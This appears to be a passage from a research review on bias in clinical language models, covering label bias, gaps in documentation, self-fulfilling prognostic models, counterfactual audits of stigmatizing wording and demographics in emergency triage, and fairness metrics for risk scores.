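Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a weaker result in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*. They gave shortened discharge notes to Llama 3.1 and tried to predict the recorded race from its embeddings. There were five racial groups of equal size, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A classifier was right about 32% of the time using an embedding averaged over the whole input, and about 23% of the time using one taken from the end of the input. This does not contradict Adam's result, because telling five groups apart from one shortened note is much harder than telling two apart from every nursing note of a hospital stay. It does suggest that 0.83 is near the upper end of what to expect.

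*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without any text. Clinical notes add the clinician's choice of words, including stigmatizing language, which is more common in some groups' notes.

### Errors in the recorded outcome

Label bias is harder to detect because an audit usually relies on the same records as the model. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have the outcome a hospital wants to predict. The records capture 90% of these cases in group A and 60% in group B, perhaps because patients in group B more often seek help elsewhere.

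| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who had the outcome | 200 | 200 |
| Cases in the records | 180 | 120 |
| Average risk predicted by a model calibrated to the records | 18% | 12% |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |

The model passes an audit that compares its predictions with the records, because the predicted and recorded rates match at 18% in group A and 12% in group B. But it understates the true risk by 2 percentage points in group A and 8 in group B. If the records miss the same share of cases at every level of risk, a threshold of 10% flags patients in group A once their true risk exceeds about 11%, but patients in group B only above about 17%. A comparison of sensitivity might show a gap, since fewer patients in group B cross the threshold, but an auditor could easily attribute it to a real difference in health because the recorded base rates also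 differ.

The model can make this error only if its input distinguishes the two groups, and notes often do. A model that could not tell the groups apart would predict about 15% for both. That is closer to fair because the true risks are equal, but the model would fail the audit because its predictions would look too low for group A and too high for group B. Recalibrating each group to its own records would fix the audit result but bring back the erroneous predictions of 18% and 12%.

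How inaccurate a label can be depends on the outcome. Hospitals have records of which patients died on their wards, but their readmission records are less complete. A label like NYUTron's, based on new admission notes, would miss patients who returned to a hospital outside the system. When an unplanned transfer to intensive care is used as the label for deterioration, the label also depends on whether staff noticed the decline and had a bed free. Patients who use health care heavily have more chances to have anything recorded. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives the example of a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These predictors are signs of frequent contact with doctors and provide little information about the risk of stroke.

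The best-known real case is the model mentioned earlier that predicted costs in place of health needs, using insurance claims rather than notes. US health systems used this commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that give extra help with complex illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

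The cause was that unequal access to care creates a gap between illness and spending. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

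Obermeyer reported in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions* that the algorithm's accurate predictions of cost produced biased predictions of health. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity test because cost was well measured. Obermeyer's team could detect the bias only because they had a separate measure of illness, built from diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

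Label bias also weakens the usual case for giving a model as much information as possible. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that adding a predictor can make a model better at predicting the recorded outcome but worse at predicting the true one. This happens when, among patients who are alike on the other predictors, the added predictor is positively related to one outcome and negatively related to the other.

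Their main example is about arrests, but a similar problem can arise with patient records. Suppose two patients each have two past episodes of depression on record. One attends a clinic that screens everybody, and the other attends one that rarely asks. The second patient has probably had unrecorded episodes, and so has a higher true risk of another. But the screening clinic will record more of its patients' future episodes, so a model trained on records learns to predict higher risk for patients who attend it. Adding the clinic's name to the model's inputs makes it better at predicting recorded episodes but shifts its estimates of actual illness in the wrong direction.

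Zanger-Tishler and co-authors tested the idea on the synthetic data that Obermeyer's team released, which imitate the original records. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 predictors, and the other used the 128 that remained after past spending and demographic details were removed. They then counted how many patients each model would enroll who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model would enroll more of these patients at every program size, and it would also enroll more Black patients.

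Predictors are harder to remove from a clinical note than 22 columns are from a table, because the note's text mixes facts about the illness with traces of where and how the patient received care. A model trained on notes to predict a biased label is therefore close to the problem case in the theorem, and choosing predictors carefully is less likely to avoid it.

### Notes that contain less information

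Even if outcomes are recorded perfectly, a model will do worse for patients whose notes leave things out. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients have a warning sign. Of these, 30% die, compared with 5% of the other 800, so 100 patients die in all. Clinicians always write the sign down for patients in group A, but only half the time for patients in group B, who are equally ill.

A model trained mostly on group A predicts a 30% risk when the note mentions the sign and 5% when it does not. With a threshold between those figures, it flags all 200 patients with the sign in group A, including 60 of the 100 who die. In group B it flags only 100 patients, including 30 of the 100 who die. Sensitivity is therefore 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The predictions for the 900 unflagged patients in group B are also too low, averaging 5% when 70 of those patients (nearly 8%) die.

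Real notes show gaps of this kind. Davenport, Sirrianni and Chisolm (2024), in *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, searched 111,078 primary care notes about 44,244 children for 178 sleep-related keywords. The adjusted odds that a note mentioned problems with sleep quality were 0.59 times as high for Black children and 0.52 times as high for Hispanic children as for White children. The keywords most typical of White children tended to be specific enough to prompt a referral, while those for other groups were more often broad descriptions such as irritability or inattentiveness. The notes do not show why these differences exist. The sleep keywords alone predicted race and ethnicity with an average AUC of 0.72, so a gap in documentation can also serve as a proxy for them.

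*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models performed worse for poorer patients when predicting death in intensive care, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks. Possible reasons include thinner records, errors in the label and differences in illness. Comparing accuracy cannot distinguish between them.

An experiment can isolate the effect of text quality by deliberately corrupting the same notes. *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes* (Koo, 2025) did this with the discharge summaries of 8,000 patients from a Boston hospital. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, predicted which groups of diagnoses would appear at each patient's next visit. Koo corrupted the notes in four ways, one at a time: deleting 20–30% of laboratory values, inserting a copy of an earlier note, replacing words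 with soundalikes ("pain" becomes "pane"), and swapping characters as a faulty scanner might ("history" becomes "h1story").

Damaging the notes hardly changed overall accuracy. Gemini's ten best guesses covered 47.9% of patients' actual diagnoses with the original notes and between 47.8% and 48.1% with the damaged ones. GPT-4o-mini stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its original 36.3%. Koo nevertheless concludes that the damage made predictions less stable for racial minorities and younger patients, and that the small size of these groups does not explain the instability.

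The detailed results give little support to that conclusion for race. No racial group's coverage shifted by more than about 1.1 points under any kind of damage, and several of the shifts were improvements. The uncertainty intervals are wider for minorities. For Gemini on the original notes, the interval for Asian patients was 4.9 times as wide, relative to the estimate, as the one for White patients. But the sample had 24 times as many White patients (5,742 against 240), and because intervals narrow with the square root of the sample size, that alone would make the interval for Asian patients 4.9 times as wide.

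The largest effects were in rare diseases. For blood and endocrine cancers among patients aged 18 to 40, GPT-4o-mini's score on a measure suited to rare outcomes fell from 0.36 to between 0.20 and 0.31, depending on how the notes were damaged. Few patients that young have these cancers, so a handful of changed predictions could account for much of the drop. It still deserves a follow-up with more patients, because an overall average would not show it.

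The experiment is also narrower than a test of documentation bias, because Koo damaged every group's notes at the same rates. It measured whether equal damage has unequal effects, but in practice some groups' notes are damaged more than others. Misspellings and lost laboratory values are also fairly mild damage, since a discharge summary often repeats its main points, whereas a model cannot reconstruct a symptom that a clinician never wrote down.

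### Care that helps to produce the outcome

Models learn from what happened to patients under the care they received. If clinicians undertreated a group in the past, more of its patients will have died, and a model trained on those deaths will predict a higher risk for similar patients today. The prediction can be accurate and still mislead a hospital about how these patients would do with better treatment. A hospital that gives more attention to high-risk patients would direct help to the undertreated group, but one that saves a scarce treatment for patients with good prospects would again withhold it from that group.

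van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when such a model causes harm without losing accuracy. Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer people, so it uses a model that predicts six-month survival and reserves the therapy for those with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumors have the worst outlook, but they also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people who gain most from it.

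Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumors and 1,000 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive for six months. A model that ranks patients by tumor growth then has an AUC of 0.60. If the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from the fast group, survival in that group falls to 20%, while survival in the slow group stays at 60%. Another 200 patients die, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Anyone monitoring accuracy would think the model had improved. A new model trained on these records would predict 20% survival for the fast group, which would make the case for withholding treatment look stronger.

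A model that processes notes may separate patients by nonmedical characteristics, such as whether a clinician called them "noncompliant", if past patients described that way did worse. If clinicians respond to the prediction of a poor outcome by offering such patients less care, the word will predict bad outcomes even more reliably in the next set of records.

Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model helped patients. If it flags high-risk patients who previously went untreated, and an effective treatment then saves many of them, its AUC falls because fewer of the patients it ranked as high-risk die. van Amsterdam and co-authors also show that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, and so has not been useful for decisions. These proofs cover a simplified setting in which patients differ in a single yes-or-no characteristic and,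 before the model was deployed, either all or none of them received the treatment. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the team's simulations produced harmful models with rising AUCs without assuming extreme treatment effects.

Appointment scheduling can also create a feedback loop. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes a scheduling model that used past missed appointments, insurance type, zip code and employment status, all of which correlate with race. Black patients ended up waiting 33% longer than others. If long waits lead some patients to give up on appointments, their records will show more missed visits, and a model retrained on those records will rate them as even less reliable.

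A model's prediction may also affect its later ones through the notes. A clinician who sees a high-risk flag may mention it in the next note, and colleagues may copy that sentence into later notes, as they do with much other text.

### What more data would fix

Training on more patients would not remove a proxy, because a model usually gets better at inferring race from text as it sees more examples. Adam's simulated model, trained on about 3,200 patients, passed on a third of the treatment gap. A model trained on many times that number would probably pass on more, up to a limit set by how clearly the notes reveal race. The harm in that case came from biased treatment decisions in the training data, and more records of the same decisions would repeat the bias.

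More data does not fix label bias either. In the example of the two groups, the more data the model has, the closer its predictions get to 18% and 12%. The cost algorithm was still biased when its manufacturer checked it on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. On one measure, bias fell by 86% after the manufacturer and the researchers changed the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and the number of active chronic conditions. By contrast, random label errors that are equally likely for everyone mostly add noise, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information generally helps in such cases.

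Unequal text is the one problem that more data would partly fix. If a group's notes are rare in the training set, adding more of them lets the model learn how clinicians write about those patients, and a larger test set narrows the wide intervals that Koo found for small groups. In the warning-sign example, more notes from group B would teach the model that patients in that group have a risk of nearly 8% when their notes lack the sign, as long as it can tell which group a patient belongs to. Inferring the group makes the predictions more accurate in this case. Sensitivity at the original threshold would still be 30%, because notes from more patients don't reveal a sign that clinicians left out. To make up for the missing sign, the model needs other information about the same patients, such as laboratory results, or clinicians need to ask about the sign and write down the answer.

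When a model's predictions influence care, the source of the data matters more than the amount. If a hospital already follows the model's advice, its records contain only outcomes under that advice, so researchers cannot use them to learn how the untreated patients would have fared with treatment. That comparison requires patients whose care did not depend on the prediction.

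## Does the wording of a note alone change a language model's decisions?

Researchers can't easily isolate the effect of a single phrase on a model's output using hospital records, because patients whom clinicians call "noncompliant" differ from other patients in many ways. In a counterfactual test, they instead take one case, change a single feature of the text, such as a phrase or the patient's stated race, and keep every clinical fact the same. They then compare the model's outputs for the two versions. Each case serves as its own control, so differences in illness between groups cannot explain the result.

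Most teams report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage (sorting patients by urgency), also reports a directional ratio, which is the number of flips that make the female version less urgent divided by the number that make the male version less urgent. Suppose a swap from male to female changes the answer for 10 of 100 patients. If five become more urgent and five less, women as a group are no worse off, although all 10 answers depended on something that should not matter. If nine of the 10 become less urgent, women as a group wait longer.

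Triage studies mostly use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale common in US emergency departments. Level 1 patients need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 5 patients are stable and probably need no tests or procedures.

Some researchers write the cases themselves, which lets them keep the facts identical but leaves no real outcome to check the model's answers against. Others edit real patients' records and can compare the model's answer with the level a nurse assigned or, better, with what later happened to the patient.

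### How much of the change is noise?

Language models also change their answers in response to trivial edits. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam cases. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. An audit that reported only the first figure would have wrongly attributed these changes to gender, when most of them came from the model's general instability.

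Yang's team therefore compares each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about as much text. They applied this method to MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence models' treatment decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect significantly larger than paraphrasing. The method can still detect bias, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

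According to Yang and co-authors, earlier counterfactual studies usually lacked such a baseline. Their results can still be informative if the answers shift consistently in one direction, because noise should push answers up about as often as down. Noise also should not grow steadily as researchers add more loaded phrases to a note.

### A single sentence of doubt

The most detailed test of stigmatizing language is *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), from Johns Hopkins University. Huang, Zhou and colleagues wrote one neutral case for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then prepared 21 substitutions for each case, seven expressing doubt about the patient, seven blame and seven disparagement. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" becomes "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" They kept vital signs and laboratory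 results the same.

Each case had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine had phrases of a single type (one, four or seven of them), and five drew between one and all 21 phrases from a mix of types. The team made 128 variants of each version by changing the patient's name, age, gender and race. In the sickle cell case the patient was always Black, so they varied sexual orientation instead of race. This gave 1,920 queries per condition for each of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open-weight models from China.

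The models had to choose one of four responses. The team scored the least responsive 0, the two in the middle 50 each and the fullest 100. For fibromyalgia, the response scored 0 was to stress the importance of following the treatment plan, and the one scored 100 was to offer the pain drug pregabalin and complete forms for adjustments at work.

Stigmatizing language moved all nine models toward less treatment. A single phrase lowered treatment scores by a statistically significant amount, and more phrases lowered them further. Expressions of doubt lowered them the most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia and smallest for sickle cell disease, where standard protocols for treating pain may have made the answers more consistent. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia is vulnerable because no laboratory test confirms it, so a model has few objective facts to weigh against the doubt.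 Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed most, and GLM-5.0 changed least.

The team also had the models fill in a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes toward a patient, with items on respect, empathy and whether the patient exaggerates. Scores fell for every model and condition. It is unclear what the answers mean when they come from a model instead of a clinician, but they could matter if a hospital uses the same model to draft messages to patients.

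Huang's team found that wording affected both treatment and attitude scores much more than demographic details did. The test is somewhat uneven because it compares as many as 21 altered phrases with a change of name, age, gender or race. Yang's team found that the length of an edit matters, so comparing one loaded phrase with one demographic detail would be fairer.

The experiment has other limits. The 128 variants make the estimates precise for four invented cases but provide little evidence about other patients. Some substitutions also change the facts slightly. For example, "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" replaces "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", which changes how often the patient takes extra medication. The experiment also had no paraphrase baseline, but the steady decline with each added dose is hard to attribute to noise.

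### Asking the model to correct itself

Huang's team tried two remedies on the model whose decisions had changed most in each condition. The first was to turn up the model's reasoning settings so that it worked through the case at length before deciding. This reduced the effect of the wording but did not remove it, and it helped less when the note had more loaded phrases. In the cirrhosis case, it barely helped Gemini 3 Flash on the notes with the most loaded phrases.

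The second remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from the rewritten version. The prompt defined doubt, blame and disparagement and told the model to keep all the clinical information. Rewriting helped less than reasoning did. Huang and colleagues conclude that models are influenced by language they struggle to identify. This fits the earlier finding that prompted models are poor at detecting such language, though Sethi and colleagues got good results on familiar notes by training a model for the task. Huang's team did not try a separate detector, which they considered impractical for hospitals.

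Even a perfect rewriter could not restore information that the original writer left out. In the neutral version of the sickle cell case, the patient has 8 to 10 pain crises a year, which typically require opioids. In the stigmatizing version, he "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently", and a rewriter could not work out the number of crises from that description.

### Real patients whose outcomes are known

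Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas paired emergency patients who looked about equally ill on arrival, of whom only one later deteriorated. They asked three open-source models which patient in each pair should have priority. Because the outcomes were known, a change of answer could be judged right or wrong. The records came from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design of the study, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. With neutral clinical information alone, all three models picked the patient who deteriorated well over half the time.

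The team then added one detail at a time, making 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail, according to Alexander (2026) in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harm with every model and in both hospitals' data. In up to 9.4% of comparisons, it turned the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results, and the models varied a lot. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

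Jarrett's team also compared neutral and stigmatizing phrasings of similar information. The stigmatizing phrasing did more damage every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the examples that UT Southwestern quotes differ in more than tone. One pair compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin that day faces different medical risks than one who is stable on treatment, so part of the difference may come from the clinical facts rather than the wording.

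Doctors who write referral letters can have a similar influence. Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Rheumatology Triage Changes With Referral Framing*, had physicians write 30 cases and reworded each three times. They ran more than 200,000 queries on five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using 57 modifications. When the text described a patient as anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes in 13.1% of answers, compared with 4.5% at baseline. When the referring clinician made a dismissive remark, the models rated cases as less urgent.

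Omar's team detected no effect of race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status or a language barrier, although they had expected social and demographic details to cause the largest errors. The effect of the clinician's remarks was consistent across all the rewordings and across models, which makes that result more robust than most.

### Evidence that race and sex do matter

Other studies suggest that wording alone does affect models' decisions. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* describes an experiment from April 2025, also led by Mahmud Omar, that gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only details such as race, gender, sexuality, income and housing. According to *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026), the models' recommendations differed by race, income, housing status and LGBTQIA+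 identity without medical justification.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, took the records of real emergency patients from a Boston hospital and made 12 copies of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups, for a total of 2,280 profiles. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. After correction for multiple comparisons, five models assigned significantly different urgency by race, and three did so by sex. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences by either.

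The largest gaps appeared between combinations of race and gender. For identical symptoms, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. Lee, Shang and co-authors can't explain this pattern, which is the opposite of the usual disparities in health care, but suggest that safety training may have caused it.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that gap to about a quarter of a level. On a larger set of records from the same hospital, however, it lowered agreement with the nurses' triage levels from 57% to 51%. Hospitals would have to weigh the gain in fairness against the loss of accuracy, although the nurses' levels also contain errors.

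*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested five open models on 120 emergency cases from the same hospital's records, changing only the race label. Switching it from White to Black altered the urgency level in between 6.2% (Phi-4) and 10.6% (Mistral) of readings. The direction of the changes suggests that they were not just noise, which the rates alone could not rule out. For Llama, 99 changes made the Black version more urgent and 11 made the White version more urgent. For Phi-4, the split was 63 to 26. Each model judged the same 120 cases 12 times, so the readings are less independent than their number implies.

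The average effect was small. Wang and colleagues also built teams in which five copies of a model discuss a case before a final step makes the decision. They tested four discussion arrangements with each model. In all 20 combinations, the final decision was slightly more urgent for Black patients, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. The largest difference is equivalent to moving seven in every 100 patients up one level.

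Comparing accuracy by race would not have revealed the gap. The models missed the nurses' assigned level by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, and this average error differed by no more than 0.034 of a level between Black and White versions. Explanations would not have revealed the gap either. Wang's team had two models explain their decisions, and none of the 1,983 rationales behind diverging decisions mentioned race.

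The team then tried to correct the final step, but neither adding an instruction to be fair nor removing every racial term from its input consistently reduced the gap. By that point, each copy had already converted the case into an urgency level, test orders and an admission decision, and those outputs passed the difference on to the final step. Telling each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the case at the start necessarily closes the gap, but other words in real notes can still reveal race.

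Sex can have a much larger effect. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested three recent models on the same neurological symptoms, including persistent headache and blurred vision, while varying the patient's age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for 96.7% of young men and 6.7% of young women. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65 the difference disappeared. The models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain that mostly affects women of childbearing age, and recommend an ordinary appointment. For men, they still considered a tumor or other mass possible.

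### Why the results disagree

| Study | Cases | Wording or framing | Race, sex or social status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 4 invented | All nine models chose less treatment | Much smaller effect than wording |
| Omar and colleagues | 30 invented | Less urgent, more often "psychological" | None detected |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Real, with outcomes | Up to 9.5% of choices turned the wrong way | No consistent harm |
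| Lee, Shang and colleagues | 190 real | Not tested | Significant in five of seven models |
| Wang and colleagues | 120 real | Not tested | 6.2–10.6% of readings changed |
| Wong | 1 invented | Not tested | Far fewer emergency referrals for young women |

Improvements in models explain at most part of the disagreement. Lee's team found demographic effects mainly in older models, and Huang's found that wording mattered more in newer ones. But Huang and Wong both tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which showed little sensitivity to demographics across Huang's four cases yet treated young men and women very differently in Wong's. Differences between the cases explain this better, because sex changes the likely diagnosis for the symptoms in Wong's cases, while Huang's patients already had a diagnosis.

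Studies also count different changes. Lee's and Wang's teams counted any change in urgency, and in Wang's study most of the changes gave Black patients higher priority. Jarrett's team counted changes that took priority away from a patient who later deteriorated, so a racial label that moved such a patient up the queue would not count as harm. The same model can therefore change its answers with race and still show no consistent harm. A patient who waits longer because someone else moved up would still have reason to object.

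A study that detects no effect may also have been too small to find one. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, obtained 960 answers from OpenAI's health tool for consumers. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black and 14.3% of White patients. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favor to 14 points against them. The study did detect a larger effect of framing in borderline cases, where remarks by family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all recommendations stayed within the range that physicians considered acceptable.

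Wang's team compared Black and White versions of the same text, whereas Jarrett's team added a detail that the record had lacked. An added detail lengthens the text and stands out, so some of its effect may be unrelated to its meaning. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) helps address this problem by using a positive and a negative version of each of 32 patient characteristics.

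### When the wording carries real information

A strong objection to all of these tests is that a model may be right to respond to the wording. A patient who misses doses is more likely to get worse, and a good clinician would want to know that. A dismissive remark in a referral letter also carries some information, because its writer has examined the patient. On this view, a model that ignored such details would be less accurate, and researchers who call every change in its predictions "bias" are penalizing it for using evidence.

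The objection is weakest for details that have no bearing on the decision. Aljohani's team tested ten open models on children's emergency cases, adding one phrase at a time about details such as race, insurance, earlier visits or psychiatric history. Their prompt listed these as invalid grounds for deciding urgency, so any changed answer also broke an instruction. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 16.0% of comparisons. After the team trained it further on about 117,000 cases with nurses' triage levels, that fell to 5.3%. But the team allows for exceptions where a detail affects clinical severity or how much history is available. A family that needs an interpreter may not have been able to describe all of a child's symptoms, so caution could be sensible.

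A model can have a low flip rate and still judge poorly. For example, a model that rated every patient at level 3 would never change its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore treats accuracy, stability under demographic changes and the correct response to changed clinical facts as separate properties. Testers can usefully pair a change of race, which usually shouldn't alter the answer, with a change in a laboratory value that should.

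To separate the effect of a fact from the effect of its wording, researchers need three versions of a note: one that omits the fact, one that states it neutrally and one that states it in loaded terms. Any change in the model's decisions between the first two measures the effect of the fact, and any further change with the third measures the effect of the wording. Huang's cirrhosis case comes close to this design because both versions include missed diuretics and trouble reaching the pharmacy, but the stigmatizing one uses the word "noncompliant" and puts "trouble" in quotation marks.

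Comparing predictions with outcomes shows whether the model's response to the wording was correct, which the three versions alone can't show. Suppose the records show that 18% of patients who miss doses return to hospital within 30 days, whether the note says "noncompliant" or describes the missed doses neutrally. A model that predicts 18% after the neutral description and 25% after "noncompliant" accounts for the missed doses correctly but gives the word too much weight. If patients described as "noncompliant" instead return 25% of the time, the word carries information that the neutral description lacks, perhaps because clinicians reserve it for patients who miss the most doses.

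In the Jarrett comparisons that Alexander describes, the researchers added the detail to the patient who later got worse, so any loss of priority was an error. The comparisons show how much a label can harm someone who needs care, but not whether frequent visitors as a group deteriorate less often than others who look equally ill.

An invented example shows why that matters. A model picks which of two patients will deteriorate and is right in 70% of pairs. With a frequent-visitor label on the patient who will deteriorate, it is right in 62%, and with the label on the other patient, in 76%. If real frequent visitors are the ones who deteriorate in half of such pairs, the model is right 69% of the time overall, almost as often as before, but it misses 38% of the frequent visitors who deteriorate and 24% of the other patients who do. If they are the ones who deteriorate in only 30% of pairs,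 overall accuracy rises to about 72%. The label is then predictive and using it improves average accuracy, but the model still misses 38% of the frequent visitors who deteriorate.

Outcome data can thus show that a phrase is predictive, but not whether a hospital should use it in decisions. The outcomes are also not neutral evidence, because poorer care for patients whom clinicians call noncompliant can itself make the word predictive.

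Wong's result raises the same problem for sex. Intracranial hypertension of that kind is more common in young women, so the models used correct statistical knowledge. They also rated the symptoms as comparably severe in men and women, at 7 to 9 out of 10. Wong argues that a triage system should decide urgency separately from the most probable diagnosis, because a less likely cause can be more dangerous.

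### From triage choices to risk scores

Almost all of this evidence comes from general-purpose models prompted to assign triage levels or choose treatments. The results may not carry over to a prognostic model trained on recorded outcomes, which learns what happened to patients whose notes contained a given word. For example, "noncompliant" might lower the urgency that a chatbot assigns but raise the readmission risk that a trained model predicts. If the hospital phones every high-risk patient, that patient would then get more help because of the word.

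The flip rate also misses changes in a model's confidence that leave its answer the same, such as a drop from 95% to 85%, as Yang and colleagues point out. For a risk score, researchers can measure the shift directly and then count how many patients it moves across the decision threshold. With a threshold of 7%, a phrase that adds one percentage point to every prediction would newly flag patients whose predicted risk had been between 6% and 7%, while a patient at 30% would be flagged either way.

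There is little direct evidence on risk scores. An opinion piece on Doximity, a network for doctors, mentions a study of 60,000 intensive-care admissions in which a model trained on notes with stigmatizing language predicted deaths less accurately. This is consistent with the wording reducing accuracy, but patients with such notes may also be harder to predict for other reasons. Only a counterfactual test on the same notes could separate the two explanations. Jarrett's experiment is the closest substitute so far, because choosing which of two patients will deteriorate amounts to ranking them by risk. However, his models gave no probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked.

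## Which measures show whether a prognostic model is fair?

To check whether a model's predictions are right for the patients in each group, an auditor compares them with recorded outcomes, one group at a time. A counterfactual test can't replace this comparison, because it shows only whether a prediction changes with the wording of a note. The auditor also has to choose which metric to compare. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* counted 63 fairness metrics in the literature. Researchers had designed only 19 of them for health care, and only one measures clinical utility, which is whether decisions made with the model do more good than harm.

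### Six comparisons between groups

Applying a threshold to the model's predictions gives four counts for each group of patients. True positives (TP) are flagged patients who have the outcome, and false positives (FP) are flagged patients who don't. False negatives (FN) are unflagged patients who have the outcome, and true negatives (TN) are unflagged patients who don't.

| Measure | Formula, within each group | What a gap means for patients |
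|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Of patients with predicted risk s, a share s has the outcome | The same score means more danger in one group, so a single threshold treats equally ill patients differently |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | The model misses more of one group's patients who go on to have the outcome |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | More patients who would have been fine receive an unneeded intervention |
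| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | A flag is less reliable in one group |
| AUC | Chance that a patient with the outcome outscores one without it | The model ranks one group's patients less well |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all patients | One group gets more of whatever a flag triggers |

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) defines calibration within groups as E[Y | ŝ, Z = z] = ŝ, where Y is 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise, ŝ is the predicted risk, and Z is the group. Predicted risks should therefore match observed rates at every level of risk in every group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser definition, which requires only that a given score correspond to the same outcome rate in each group. A model that predicted twice the true risk for every patient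 would meet it.

To measure miscalibration, auditors sort a group's patients into bins by predicted risk and compare the average prediction with the observed outcome rate in each bin. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a paper on audit methods, uses both the average error, weighted by the number of patients in each bin, and the largest error in any bin. The two can differ a lot. If predictions are off by 1 percentage point in a bin of 900 patients and by 20 points in a bin of 100, the average error is 2.9 points and the largest is 20.

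A model can rank patients equally well in every group and still be miscalibrated in some. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, AUC was nearly the same for women and men, for rural and other residents, and for people with stable and unstable housing. Calibration error differed by more than 20% in several of these comparisons. The researchers applied one recalibration to all patients, which improved calibration overall but widened the differences between groups.

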